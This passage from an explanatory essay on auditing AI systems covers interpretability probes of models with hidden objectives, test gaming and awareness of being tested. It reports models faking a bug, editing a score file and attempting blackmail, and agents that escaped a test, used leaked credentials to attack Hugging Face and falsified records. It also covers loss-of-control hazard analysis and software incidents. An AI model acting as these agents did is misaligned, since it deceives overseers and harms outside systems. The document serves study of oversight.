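4. Apply the network's own last step, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and list the tokens that score highest.

The averaging separates what the activations make the model likely to say in general from what they do in one context, so the result is not simply a prediction of the next word. For instance, when the model read code with a bug that nobody had pointed out, the list contained "ERROR".

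Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes how the researchers checked these lists by changing patterns inside the model. They gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" partway through the network, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another experiment, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" while the model answered four questions. The capital became Beijing, the language Chinese, the continent Asia and the currency the yuan.

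This partly answers the kind of question that Byrnes thought might take decades. A researcher can now say that the model answered 8 and not 6 because its activations represented a spider, and can show that changing that representation changes the answer. Sotala's guess therefore looks better than it did in 2023. But the explanation covers only one step. Gurnee and colleagues do not know what mechanism brings a concept into this set, and some swaps failed, mostly when the original concept was not strongly active.

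The researchers call the patterns that the lens can find the J-space. At any moment it contains a few dozen concepts and makes up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers suppressed Claude's J-space, Claude could still write fluently and pull facts out of a passage, but its performance on problems that require several steps of reasoning fell to near zero. They compare the J-space to the global workspace, a theory from neuroscience in which a small amount of information becomes available to many of the brain's specialised processes at once.

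Anthropic was studying its own model, but outsiders have checked some of the work. The researchers released code for the method, and the company invited commentaries. Neel Nanda, who leads a similar team at Google DeepMind, wrote one of them and replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists behind the workspace theory, and their colleagues call the discovery an important step towards interpretability, whatever it implies about consciousness (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). They also list differences from the brain, such as the near absence of self-sustaining activity.

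### Searching for a planted objective

Someone who searches an ordinary model for hidden objectives cannot know how many they missed, so in 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted one in a model. They trained it to believe that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, had a fixed set of biases, such as preferring answers that recommend bottled water and recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to satisfy these biases and to conceal from users that it was doing so.

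Marks and colleagues then held an auditing game in which teams tried to discover the objective. Some teams had black-box access, so they could only run the model and read its answers. Others had white-box access and could also examine its internals.

Gurnee and colleagues later applied the Jacobian lens to this model and to a version without the planted objective. They used neutral prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", prompts that might trigger a bias, such as a request for a banana bread recipe, and questions about the model itself. For all three kinds of prompt, "reward" or "bias" consistently appeared among the top 25 words at the start of the answer in the model with the objective. Neither word ever appeared in the version without it. The logit lens, an older method that does not correct for differences between layers, found neither word in the model with the objective.

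That result is clear, but the researchers knew which words to look for. The rest of each list was mostly words such as "assistant", "chat" and "bot". An auditor who knew nothing about the objective might easily have overlooked "reward", since it is an unsurprising word to find in a model trained with rewards.

They also tested a model that its developers had first trained on invented documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks. When the developers then trained it on real coding tasks, it often cheated and began to misbehave in other ways too. After safety training, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved as a coding agent.

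Gurnee and colleagues gave this model 40 ordinary programming requests and counted how often words related to deception appeared among the lens's top ten words. One request was for a function that checks credit card numbers. For a normal model, the list at the start of the answer included "code", "request" and "prompt". For the model that had learned to cheat, it included "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick", although nothing in the request suggested deception. Words like these already appeared after training on the invented documents, before the model had practised cheating. They became less frequent after safety training but did not disappear.

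The lens found no sign of deception in any version of the model on requests unrelated to programming. An auditor who examined only conversations would have wrongly concluded that the model was fine.

### Audits of released models

Anthropic has applied the lens to models that people use. In a test before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a program, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model made this decision and then "fake", before the model had written anything about deception. In another test, Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. As it typed the false values, the lens showed "manipulation".

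These words need interpreting, because the same word can mean that a model is deceiving somebody or that somebody is trying to deceive the model. In a test of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic also discussed in the model's system card (its published report on the model), an auditing program returned invented search results claiming that the company had disbanded its interpretability team. The lens again showed "fake", along with "injection" and "fraud", but this time the words described the search results.

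Gurnee and colleagues present these audits as case studies, which do not show how often the lens flags innocent behaviour or misses misconduct. Auditors would need both rates to rely on it.

The most informative audit combined the lens with an intervention. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an e-mail assistant that discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Earlier versions of Claude had sometimes responded with blackmail. As Sonnet 4.5 read the e-mails, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model recognised the scenario as artificial.

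The researchers then removed the patterns for 28 tokens related to testing, such as "simulation" and "mock", and ran the scenario again. In 180 runs with the patterns intact, the model called the scenario a test in its written reasoning 71% of the time and never attempted blackmail. In 180 runs with the patterns removed, it mentioned a test 3% of the time and attempted blackmail in 13 runs (7%).

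Access to the network's internals showed that the model's good behaviour depended partly on treating the situation as a test. A tester who only ran the original scenario 180 times would have recorded perfect behaviour and missed this. The result is still some way from predicting what Sonnet 4.5 would do in a real office. Even with the patterns removed, the model declined to blackmail anyone in 93% of runs, usually on ethical grounds. A network with some of its activations deleted may also behave differently from an intact one that recognises that a situation is real.

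### Why finding nothing proves little

An intervention can show that a feature is present and affects what the model does, but none of these methods can yet show that a model contains nothing harmful. Gurnee and colleagues write that they "do not feel comfortable" claiming that monitoring the J-space is sufficient, or that every sophisticated plan must appear there.

Their main reason is that well-practised behaviour can bypass the J-space. When Claude read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, it said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. A model that had practised some kind of misbehaviour as thoroughly as Spanish grammar might misbehave without anything suspicious appearing in the list. The researchers cannot predict in general which tasks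 will use the J-space.

A model's account of how it does things may also be wrong. Dehaene and Naccache point to earlier work in which a language model's explanation of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it got the result. The lens, which finds the concepts that a model is poised to put into words, seems to miss such processes too.

The lens also has more ordinary limitations. It can only show concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a plan whose main idea has no short name might not appear clearly. It does not show how concepts fit together, so a list containing "refund", "refuse" and "customer" could come from an agent that is following the shop's policy or one that is cheating people. Some lists make no sense, and most lists from roughly the first third of the network are noise.

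Anthropic calls the lens an imperfect method that only approximately captures the structure it is meant to reveal. The figure of less than a tenth shows how much an auditor would leave out by relying on the lens alone. It does not measure how much of the model researchers can explain, because other methods reveal some of the rest and nobody fully understands even the part inside the J-space.

The amount of output is also a problem. Listing ten words for each token of an 8,000-token transcript produces 80,000 words for each layer, about the length of a novel. People would have to use software to search the lists for words they had chosen in advance, much as Gurnee and colleagues counted words related to deception.

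Gurnee and colleagues suggest using the lens to flag transcripts for people to review. This is sensible because the lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer and no extra training, so a company could run it on a great many conversations. People would still have to read the flagged transcripts, and a company whose engineers approve half of their colleagues' code changes without comment may not read them any more carefully.

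## Interactions that no single component's code describes

In the spring of 2011, two Amazon booksellers, profnath and bordeebook, were selling new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Adweek takes these figures from Michael Eisen, an evolutionary biologist at UC Berkeley who watched the prices for more than a week. Each rule makes sense on its own. The first keeps profnath slightly cheaper, and bordeebook may have been counting on its reputation to justify charging more.

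Each rule takes one line of code. This program runs them together, starting from $100:

```
bordeebook = 100
for day in range(52):
    profnath = 0.9983 * bordeebook
    bordeebook = 1.270589 * profnath
```

Each round multiplies the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so the price doubles roughly every three days. It passes $1 million in the 39th round and $23 million in the 52nd.

Something very similar happened on Amazon. When a member of Eisen's lab went to buy a copy, used ones started at $35.54 and the two new ones at $1,730,045.91, according to Neatorama's *The $24 Million Book on Amazon* (2011). Eleven more rounds of the two rules would take that price to about $23.66 million, very close to the peak of $23,698,655.93 that The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) reports for April 18. Then profnath noticed, and the next day its price fell to $106.23. Bordeebook's price soon fell to $134.97,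 which Eisen pointed out is again 1.27059 times as much.

The fault lies in the combination of the two rules. If the product of their multipliers is above 1, the price climbs without limit, and if it is below 1, the price sinks towards zero. Someone who read only profnath's program would have had no reason to object to 0.9983. Anyone who saw both lines in one file could find the problem by multiplying the two numbers, but the sellers were competitors and presumably never saw each other's code. Eisen worked out both rules without seeing either program, by watching the prices, which neither seller seems to have been doing.

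### Weak emergence

Philosophers call a fact about a whole system weakly emergent if it follows from the rules of the system's parts but people can derive it only by simulating the system step by step. The booksellers' spiral doesn't quite qualify. The price after n rounds is 100 × 1.268ⁿ, so people can calculate the price after round 52 without working through the first 51.

One example is the Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of square cells that are either live or dead. Each cell has eight neighbours. At every step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. One pattern of five live cells, called a glider, reappears every four steps one cell further along a diagonal, so it appears to move across the grid. The rules refer only to a cell's state and its neighbours, not to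 movement. People can now predict what a glider will do because somebody once worked through the steps. But no method can always tell whether a pattern will die out, because some patterns can carry out any computation, and such a method would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The two examples call for different remedies. With the booksellers, reading both programs together instead of just one would have been enough. In the Game of Life, the inspector can already see the whole system but still can't tell what will happen by reading the code. An inspector who has the rules and the starting position can, however, run a copy and see the result before anything real depends on it. People can therefore use code to simulate weakly emergent behavior that they can't predict by reading alone, provided they have access to all the parts.

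Choosing the right unit to inspect is harder when there are many components. Ten components form 45 pairs, while a hundred form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Some faults appear only when three components interact. Inspectors can't read every combination, so they have to guess which ones matter.

### Pricing programs that learn

The booksellers' rules at least included the rival's price, but programs that learn their prices by trial and error can interact in ways that appear nowhere in their code.

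Suppose two shops buy the same model of kettle for $10 and each lets a program choose its selling price. Each program keeps a table that estimates, for every combination of yesterday's two prices, how much profit each possible price today would bring, including profit on later days. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, occasionally tries another, and adjusts the estimate for the price it chose according to what it earned.

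If both shops charge $20, each might sell 10 kettles a day and make $100. A shop that cuts its price to $18 might sell 18 kettles and make $144 that day. But if the other program has learned to respond to a cut by dropping to $12, and both shops then sell 12 kettles a day at that price for four days, the shop that cut first makes $240 in five days instead of the $500 it would have made at $20. Once its estimates reflect this, the program stays at $20. Neither program has an instruction to keep prices high, and they have not exchanged messages.

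Economists call this algorithmic collusion, and they study it mainly in simulated markets, where they know the costs and can calculate the competitive price. In a real market, a high price is weak evidence of collusion, since the kettles may cost more than an outsider thinks. A better test is to force one program to cut its price for a day and watch the other. If the other program retaliates and both prices then return to their earlier level, the threat of retaliation was probably keeping them high.

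An inspector could also read the table. If each program can choose among 20 prices, there are 400 combinations of yesterday's prices and 8,000 estimates. The inspector could look up the row for "I charged $20 and my rival charged $18" and see that $12 has the highest estimate. But the source code contains only the rule for updating the table, and would be the same in a pair of programs that had learned to compete. If a shop replaced the table with a neural network, there would be no row to look up. Even a readable table shows how one shop responds to the other, not what the two will do together.

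### Two copies of one program at Amazon

In October 2025, two copies of the same program interfered with each other at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. This took down DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, in AWS's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how it happened.

Computers find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address book, which translates names into numerical addresses. AWS has so many machines that software keeps the entries up to date. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan that lists the addresses to use. Another, the Enactor, puts the latest plan into effect. For reliability, AWS ran three independent copies of the Enactor in separate groups of data centres. Late in the evening of October 19, this happened:

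1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, and started applying it to one entry after another. It ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
3. The second Enactor picked up one of the newer plans, quickly applied it everywhere, and began its clean-up, which deletes plans that are much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same moment, the first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main entry and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It didn't repeat its check, which was by now badly out of date.
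5. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use. The main entry for DynamoDB was left with no addresses, and in a state that prevented any Enactor from repairing it.

This was a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in a particular order. Each step is reasonable, since a program should check that its plan is new, retry when delayed, and clear away old files. The extra Enactors were there to make the system more reliable, but the collision could not have happened with only one.

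Someone could probably have found the fault by reading the code, since both colliding processes ran the same program, and checking something once and acting on it later is a well-known mistake. But they would have had to imagine two copies running at once, one so slow that the other could finish and start cleaning up. They couldn't have learned from the code how slow an Enactor can get, because that depends on the network and on what the other copies are doing. AWS calls the defect latent, meaning that it was there unnoticed until the timing exposed it.

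Engineers identified the DNS entry as the source of the trouble at 12:38 AM Pacific time, 50 minutes after the outage began, and had restored all the DNS information by 2:25 AM. But the outage had also disrupted the system that launches virtual machines. That system keeps a lease on every physical server, a temporary claim that it has to renew every few minutes. The leases had been expiring while the database was down, and now a huge number needed renewing at once. The work took so long that renewals timed out before they finished. Retrying a failed renewal is sensible for one server, but with so many failing across the region, the retries lengthened the queue and kept the system from catching up. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers tried several remedies before they limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines that managed the leases.

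A third problem began at 5:30 AM. New virtual machines were going into service before their network settings had reached them. They failed health checks even though nothing was wrong with them, so the software took them out of service and put them back when the next check succeeded. This cycle overloaded the health-checking system, which began to remove working capacity. At 9:36 AM engineers switched off the automatic removal. The event ended at 2:20 PM, more than fourteen hours after it started. AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactor worldwide until it could fix the race condition.

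AWS wrote this account of its own failure, and outsiders can't check it against the code. It is still a useful source on interactions because it describes several of them step by step, and the company had little to gain by inventing such a fault.

### Seven hundred agents and another company's servers

A much stranger case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents tried to pass a test by breaking out of the company's test environment and attacking outside systems. Their main target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, required each agent to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness and retrieve a string of characters, called a flag, as proof.

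OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. But the agents installed software packages from a shared store, and one of them found that it could leave a note there that others could read. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what followed. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In outline:

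- **July 8.** An agent that was stuck on an impossible task asked for help on a new message board. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages.
- **July 9 and 10.** Hundreds of agents took up joint projects to fool the program that would score them. One agent found Hugging Face login credentials that somebody had exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board.
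- **July 11.** After an agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers give up unrelated data, hundreds of others dropped what they were doing to join in. By the afternoon about 700 had taken part.
- **July 12 and 13.** Many of the agents' runs ended at the same moment, for reasons that the investigators don't know, and the attack petered out.

In total, about 1,200 agents used the board between July 8 and July 13, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

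Some of this can be explained without interaction, because an agent that habitually looks for loopholes is dangerous by itself when its task is hopeless. Many agents tried to cheat before they had met any others, although their instructions told them to use only the intended weakness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that signs of complex cheating had been rising during a training run that contributed to the main model. It also reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

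Several behaviors, though, depended on the agents being in a group. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Recruiters on the board looked for agents with little of their budget left and pressed them to volunteer. An agent trying only to pass its own test would have had no reason to do these things. One agent, which the report calls PHASEONE[big], handed out hundreds of assignments. While it was active, it gave out an estimated 10% of all assignments on the board, and closer to 20% at the start, on July 9. Agents who accepted its assignments passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work traceable to PHASEONE[big].

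Agents also took up one another's goals. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. Many of them wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary", one wrote. Another paused, reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. A third then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

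Much of the agents' effort resulted from a misunderstanding. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But some had read the published paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check that they had used the intended weakness. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first evening. Instead they spent days trying to deceive a check that didn't exist, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how it worked. Someone who had read the scorer's source code would have learned that there was no such check, but not what the agents would do, because they were acting on a belief that was written in neither the scorer nor their instructions.

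As at AWS, the interacting parts were mostly copies of each other. About 95% of the agents ran on one internal model, and most of the rest on OpenAI's publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol. This probably made cooperation easier, because a trick that worked for one agent would usually work for the next, and a message that persuaded one would persuade many. For the same reason, testing a single copy would have been a poor guide to how 1,200 would behave together. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised messages began as a carry-over from training agents to collaborate. If so, the tendency was in the weights before the agents had anywhere to leave messages.

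Wijk and colleagues are cautious about how much the cooperation achieved. The board reached milestones that they think a single agent could not have, but it never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period they studied, and some of the coordination may have been a distraction. Agents also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause.

### Which records revealed the attack

Hugging Face found the attack by monitoring. According to SecurityBrief UK, the company uses language models to find significant signals in its security data, and several of these signals together exposed the intrusion. Its staff then ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to rebuild the timeline. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, concluded that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the intrusion from start to finish, but didn't name the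 system's owner.

OpenAI learned of its own part from a different record. On July 19 a monitoring tool reported unusual requests connected with the package store, but nothing yet linked them to Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report says investigators made the connection the next day through Hugging Face credentials they found among files that the agents had stored in an account with an outside company. When they told Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials because an attacker had taken them. Hugging Face had also come across the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation. The evidence linking the events was split between the two companies and did not include source code.

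Wijk and colleagues later investigated why the agents had acted as they did. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity in that period.

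The investigators learned things from these records that they could not have learned from any code, such as why the agents wanted to attack Hugging Face. But someone who spent one minute on each message or file would need about 29 working weeks to read the board, and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. These agents made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues found no case of these agents lying, but doubt they would have caught one.

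The agents had also tampered with some of the records. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent at some point appeared to run one command while actually running another. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler cases. In his summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) adds that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and were trying to fool an automatic scorer. The falsified records will still mislead people who read them.

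OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators, and could remove confidential information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They also admit that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected how they drafted the report. The two reports and Hugging Face's account agree on the main facts.

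### Running the parts together, and breaking them

Simulation is the most direct way to look for a hidden interaction. If either bookseller had guessed the other's rule, they could have run the four-line program at the start of this section and seen the price rise to more than ten times its starting value within ten rounds.

Race conditions are harder to simulate because the order of events matters. Two processes that each take 10 steps can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three can interleave in over 5 trillion. Ordinary testing tries a few of these orders. A model checker, a program that explores a simplified model of the system, can cover all of them by grouping the orders that make no difference. It would find the Enactors' collision if the model allowed an Enactor to stall for long enough, but not if the modeller had assumed that an Enactor always finishes promptly.

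Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault in a working system, or a realistic copy of it, and watching what happens. An engineer could freeze one Enactor halfway through its list, let the others carry on, and then release it. AWS is taking a similar approach to the lease problem by adding tests of the lease system's recovery to its existing scale tests, so that engineers can see whether a future change brings the problem back. As with the healthcare operator's recreated failures, the method shows only the effects of faults that somebody thought to cause.

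Both methods are harder to use safely with agents. A simulation of two pricing rules is harmless because nothing in it can act on the world, but a realistic simulation of a thousand agents needs a thousand real agents with real tools. Tests of agents can do harm, as the attack on Hugging Face did when it took place during a test.

### Hazard analysis

Safety engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry have long looked for accidents in which no part fails. One of their methods is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a failure to keep a system under control and not as a chain of broken components. *RL-STPA* (2026) lists its five steps. Applied with hindsight to the AWS outage, they might go like this:

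1. **Define the purpose.** The loss to prevent is that customers cannot reach the database. The hazard is an address entry with nothing in it.
2. **Model the control structure.** The Planner, the three Enactors and the clean-up all act on the same entry. Draw what each can do to it, and what information each gets back.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** Deleting a plan is safe unless the plan is in use.
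4. **Find out how they could come about.** The clean-up judges plans by their age and doesn't ask whether one is in use. A slow Enactor could put an old plan back into use.
5. **Derive requirements.** Never delete the active plan, whatever its age.

In the third step, the analyst asks when deleting a plan would be dangerous. This doesn't require predicting the delay, which the analyst need not consider until the fourth step. But the analyst needs to have drawn the clean-up as something that acts on the entry, which is harder than it looks in hindsight.

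In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company whose own coding agents write changes to its software. They had no access to a real one, so they based their description on published safety policies, risk reports and laws. They assumed that the company already had reasonable safeguards, including monitoring, restricted environments and human review of code, and asked how people could still lose the ability to check, undo or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm.

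In their STPA model, three controllers influence the company's code: the safety team, the software engineer and the coding agent. One of the unsafe actions they identify is ordering an agent's shutdown too late. This can happen without any malfunction, because the company's decision procedure takes time or because the warning is sitting in a queue. The public record makes both delays plausible. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI has reported that its monitoring of internal coding agents takes about 30 minutes to review a session, and Anthropic's second stage of human review handles about 30 summaries a week.

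The second method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), begins with the assumption that every part works as designed, and asks whether ordinary variation in how people and programs do their jobs can add up to trouble. Carlucci and colleagues describe four ways it might:

- **Drift.** The company's policies shape the developer, the agent, the code review and the monitoring all at once. Under the same pressure to work faster, people add exceptions, retire alarms that never ring and leave review rules as they were while the volume of code grows. Each change is sensible, and together they weaken every safeguard in the same direction.
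- **A new model.** The company upgrades the agent overnight, but has tuned its monitors to the old one.
- **Saturation.** The agent writes code, tests and documentation, and later reads them as a guide to what is normal. If it has a systematic bias, the bias ends up in the tests that are supposed to catch it.
- **Anchoring.** The agent's change arrives with the agent's explanation. A reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code does what it says, and may never form an independent view.

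The last two suggest that a company could have people read every line of its code and still get less and less protection from doing so, because the agent increasingly supplies both the code and the standard people use to judge it.

The third method looks for missing pieces in a plan for how an organisation will be run. When Carlucci and colleagues applied it to the published policies, they found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The policies named no person or team responsible for four important actions, including pausing or restricting a model. They named an officer who could allow a model to be used inside the company before its full audit, but nobody who could narrow its use. The companies may well have such people and not mention them.

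How much of this happens is unknown. Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed any of their findings, which would take operating data that only the companies have. They also didn't rank the hazards by likelihood or severity, and they used language models to suggest many of the candidate scenarios, so the list may be skewed. Other analysts would draw the system differently. Some support for one part of the drift pattern comes from the software company that He and colleagues studied, where people reviewed a smaller share of code changes as the number of changes grew.

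The attack on Hugging Face, a few weeks after the study appeared, was an unplanned test of the method. The study correctly assumed that people would find restrictions incomplete, and cautioned that warnings can arrive too late. But its FRAM model represents the coding agent as a single function, with no line for messages between agents. The study's baseline also assumed that the way companies set up their systems would limit communication between copies of a model, although the study cited Anthropic's admission that models "will discover unmonitored channels". OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other notes since May. FRAM also assumes that everyone in the system is doing their best under imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues point out that this stops being true if an agent is working to evade the controls.

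## Whether alterations take hold

Once people know that an autonomous system is doing something wrong, they must find the cause, write a change, install it on every running copy, and check for side effects, all before the harm is done. A mistake at one step often goes unnoticed until a later one.

Even ordinary source code, which people wrote and can read, is hard to correct reliably. Yin, Yuan and colleagues, in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, examined fixes to Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes they sampled, all for bugs in released software, were wrong and affected users. The share was 39% for concurrency bugs, the same type as the collision between Amazon's Enactors. Developers who had never touched the relevant files wrote 27% of the wrong fixes. Engineers who have to repair code that an agent wrote have often never worked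 on it before either.

Even if readers found all ten of a program's serious defects, the chance that all ten first fixes were right would be between 6% and 20% at these error rates, assuming the fixes were independent of each other. A wrong fix can also start a series of repairs. In *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues describe how a change that restores a broken feature may break another, which then needs its own repair.

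Failed fixes are tolerable for most software because people can try again. If one fix in five fails, a bug takes 1.25 attempts on average, and the second attempt can usually wait a week. But some systems do a great deal of damage in the meantime.

### Seven servers out of eight

Knight Capital was an American broker whose trades generally made up about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, it lost more than $460 million because a software update had reached only seven of its eight servers. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled a case brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

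Knight's order router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained code for Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used to count the shares it had traded and stop when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again.

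In July 2012 Knight's engineers wrote code for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. To switch it on, they reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, and they meant to delete Power Peg's code. But a technician did not copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and no second person checked. The setting therefore started the new programme on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth, and Power Peg no longer stopped when it should.

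On the morning of August 1, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed such messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Then the eighth server began repeatedly sending orders for customer requests it had already filled. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed another $3.15 billion worth.

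The engineers tried to find the fault while the program went on trading. In one attempt, they undid the latest change, usually a sensible step, by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made Power Peg accessible again on those servers, and incoming orders switched it on, spreading the fault from one server to all eight.

Access to source code did not protect Knight, which had all of it. People had written the program, and it didn't learn or rewrite itself. A reviewer might well have found nothing wrong with the new code, because the fault was that one of the eight servers didn't have it. Comparing the servers would have revealed the problem in minutes.

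The order lists several simple measures that might have prevented the loss, including having a second person check the installation and retesting Power Peg in 2005. Knight also had no automatic limit that could block orders when its positions grew too large. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it. An enforced limit would have worked without anyone knowing the cause. Disconnecting the program would have worked too, but the staff had no guidance about when to do that. Knight lost about $10 million for each minute of trading, which closely fits Wiener's warning that understanding may arrive too late.

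Earlier, in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had mistakenly used leftover test data to quote prices in the real market, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders. The SEC criticised Knight for making only changes "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring".

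Still, Knight knew where all eight copies of its program were, while a company that publishes a model's weights can't know where every copy is. If it later corrects the weights, everyone who downloaded the old version still has it. Programs can also copy themselves, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, where correcting one version leaves related versions unchanged.

### Finding the lines that set Grok off

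The instructions in an agent's harness are usually in ordinary English, which anybody can read and edit, so they ought to be easier to correct than code. In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began to post offensive messages. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI traced the posts to an update at about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, which had brought some deprecated instructions back into use. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot. As at Knight, old material that was supposed to be inactive had become active again.

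xAI then had to work out which instructions were responsible. The statement that Willison (2025) reproduces blames three lines. The first told Grok to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The third asked it to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

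A reader would probably have been suspicious of the first of these lines, but the other two could come from a respectable company's style guide. Yet xAI singled out the one about tone for making Grok go along with earlier posts in a thread, however unsavoury. The effect depended on users' posts, which aren't in the instructions.

xAI found the lines by experiment. It used what its statement calls "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation removes one part of a system to see whether the behaviour goes away. With 30 lines of instructions, an engineer would run the model 30 times on the same posts, leaving out a different line each time, and repeat the whole exercise because a model's answers vary. This can miss a cause when either of two lines is enough to produce the behaviour, since removing only one then changes nothing. Testing every pair as well would take another 435 runs. xAI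 didn't say how many tests it ran or how clear the results were, and nobody outside the company seems to have checked them.

Even so, this is an encouraging case for alteration. The company found a cause in text it could edit, and could remove the lines for all users at once. The fix took longer than Knight had, and Grok was posting messages, not trading shares.

### Changing weights

Often no instruction is at fault, and the behaviour comes from the model's weights. People can change these in two ways.

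The usual way to alter a model is to retrain it. Developers collect examples of the behavior they want and run gradient descent again, starting from the existing weights. The other way is direct editing, in which they calculate a change to particular weights without further training.

Suppose one layer of a network multiplies each incoming pattern by a table of weights W. When the pattern k comes in, the layer produces Wk, and engineers want it to produce v. They can replace the table with

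W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

where kᵀ is k written as a row, so that kᵀk is a single number. The new table gives exactly v for the pattern k. For any other pattern x, the output moves by (v − Wk) times kᵀx / kᵀk, which measures how much x overlaps with k. For example, if k is (1, 0) and x is (0.6, 0.8), x receives 60% of a correction that was meant only for k. A pattern that doesn't overlap with k at all, such as (0, 1), is safe. But interpretability researchers generally think that networks represent far more concepts than a layer has numbers, in which case most patterns must overlap a little with many others.

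Retraining a model to change one behavior can change others. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to fit the new examples, but the same weights also help to produce every other answer. If all the examples show the model refusing dangerous requests, one way to reduce the error is to make it refuse more requests of every kind. By contrast, raising a shop's refund limit from 50 to 5,000 in a settings file doesn't usually change how the program reads addresses.

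Both methods can remove or weaken unwanted behaviour, as optimists in the white-box dispute emphasised. But some behaviour that researchers trained into models has survived later attempts to remove it. The question is how often the attempts work and what else they change.

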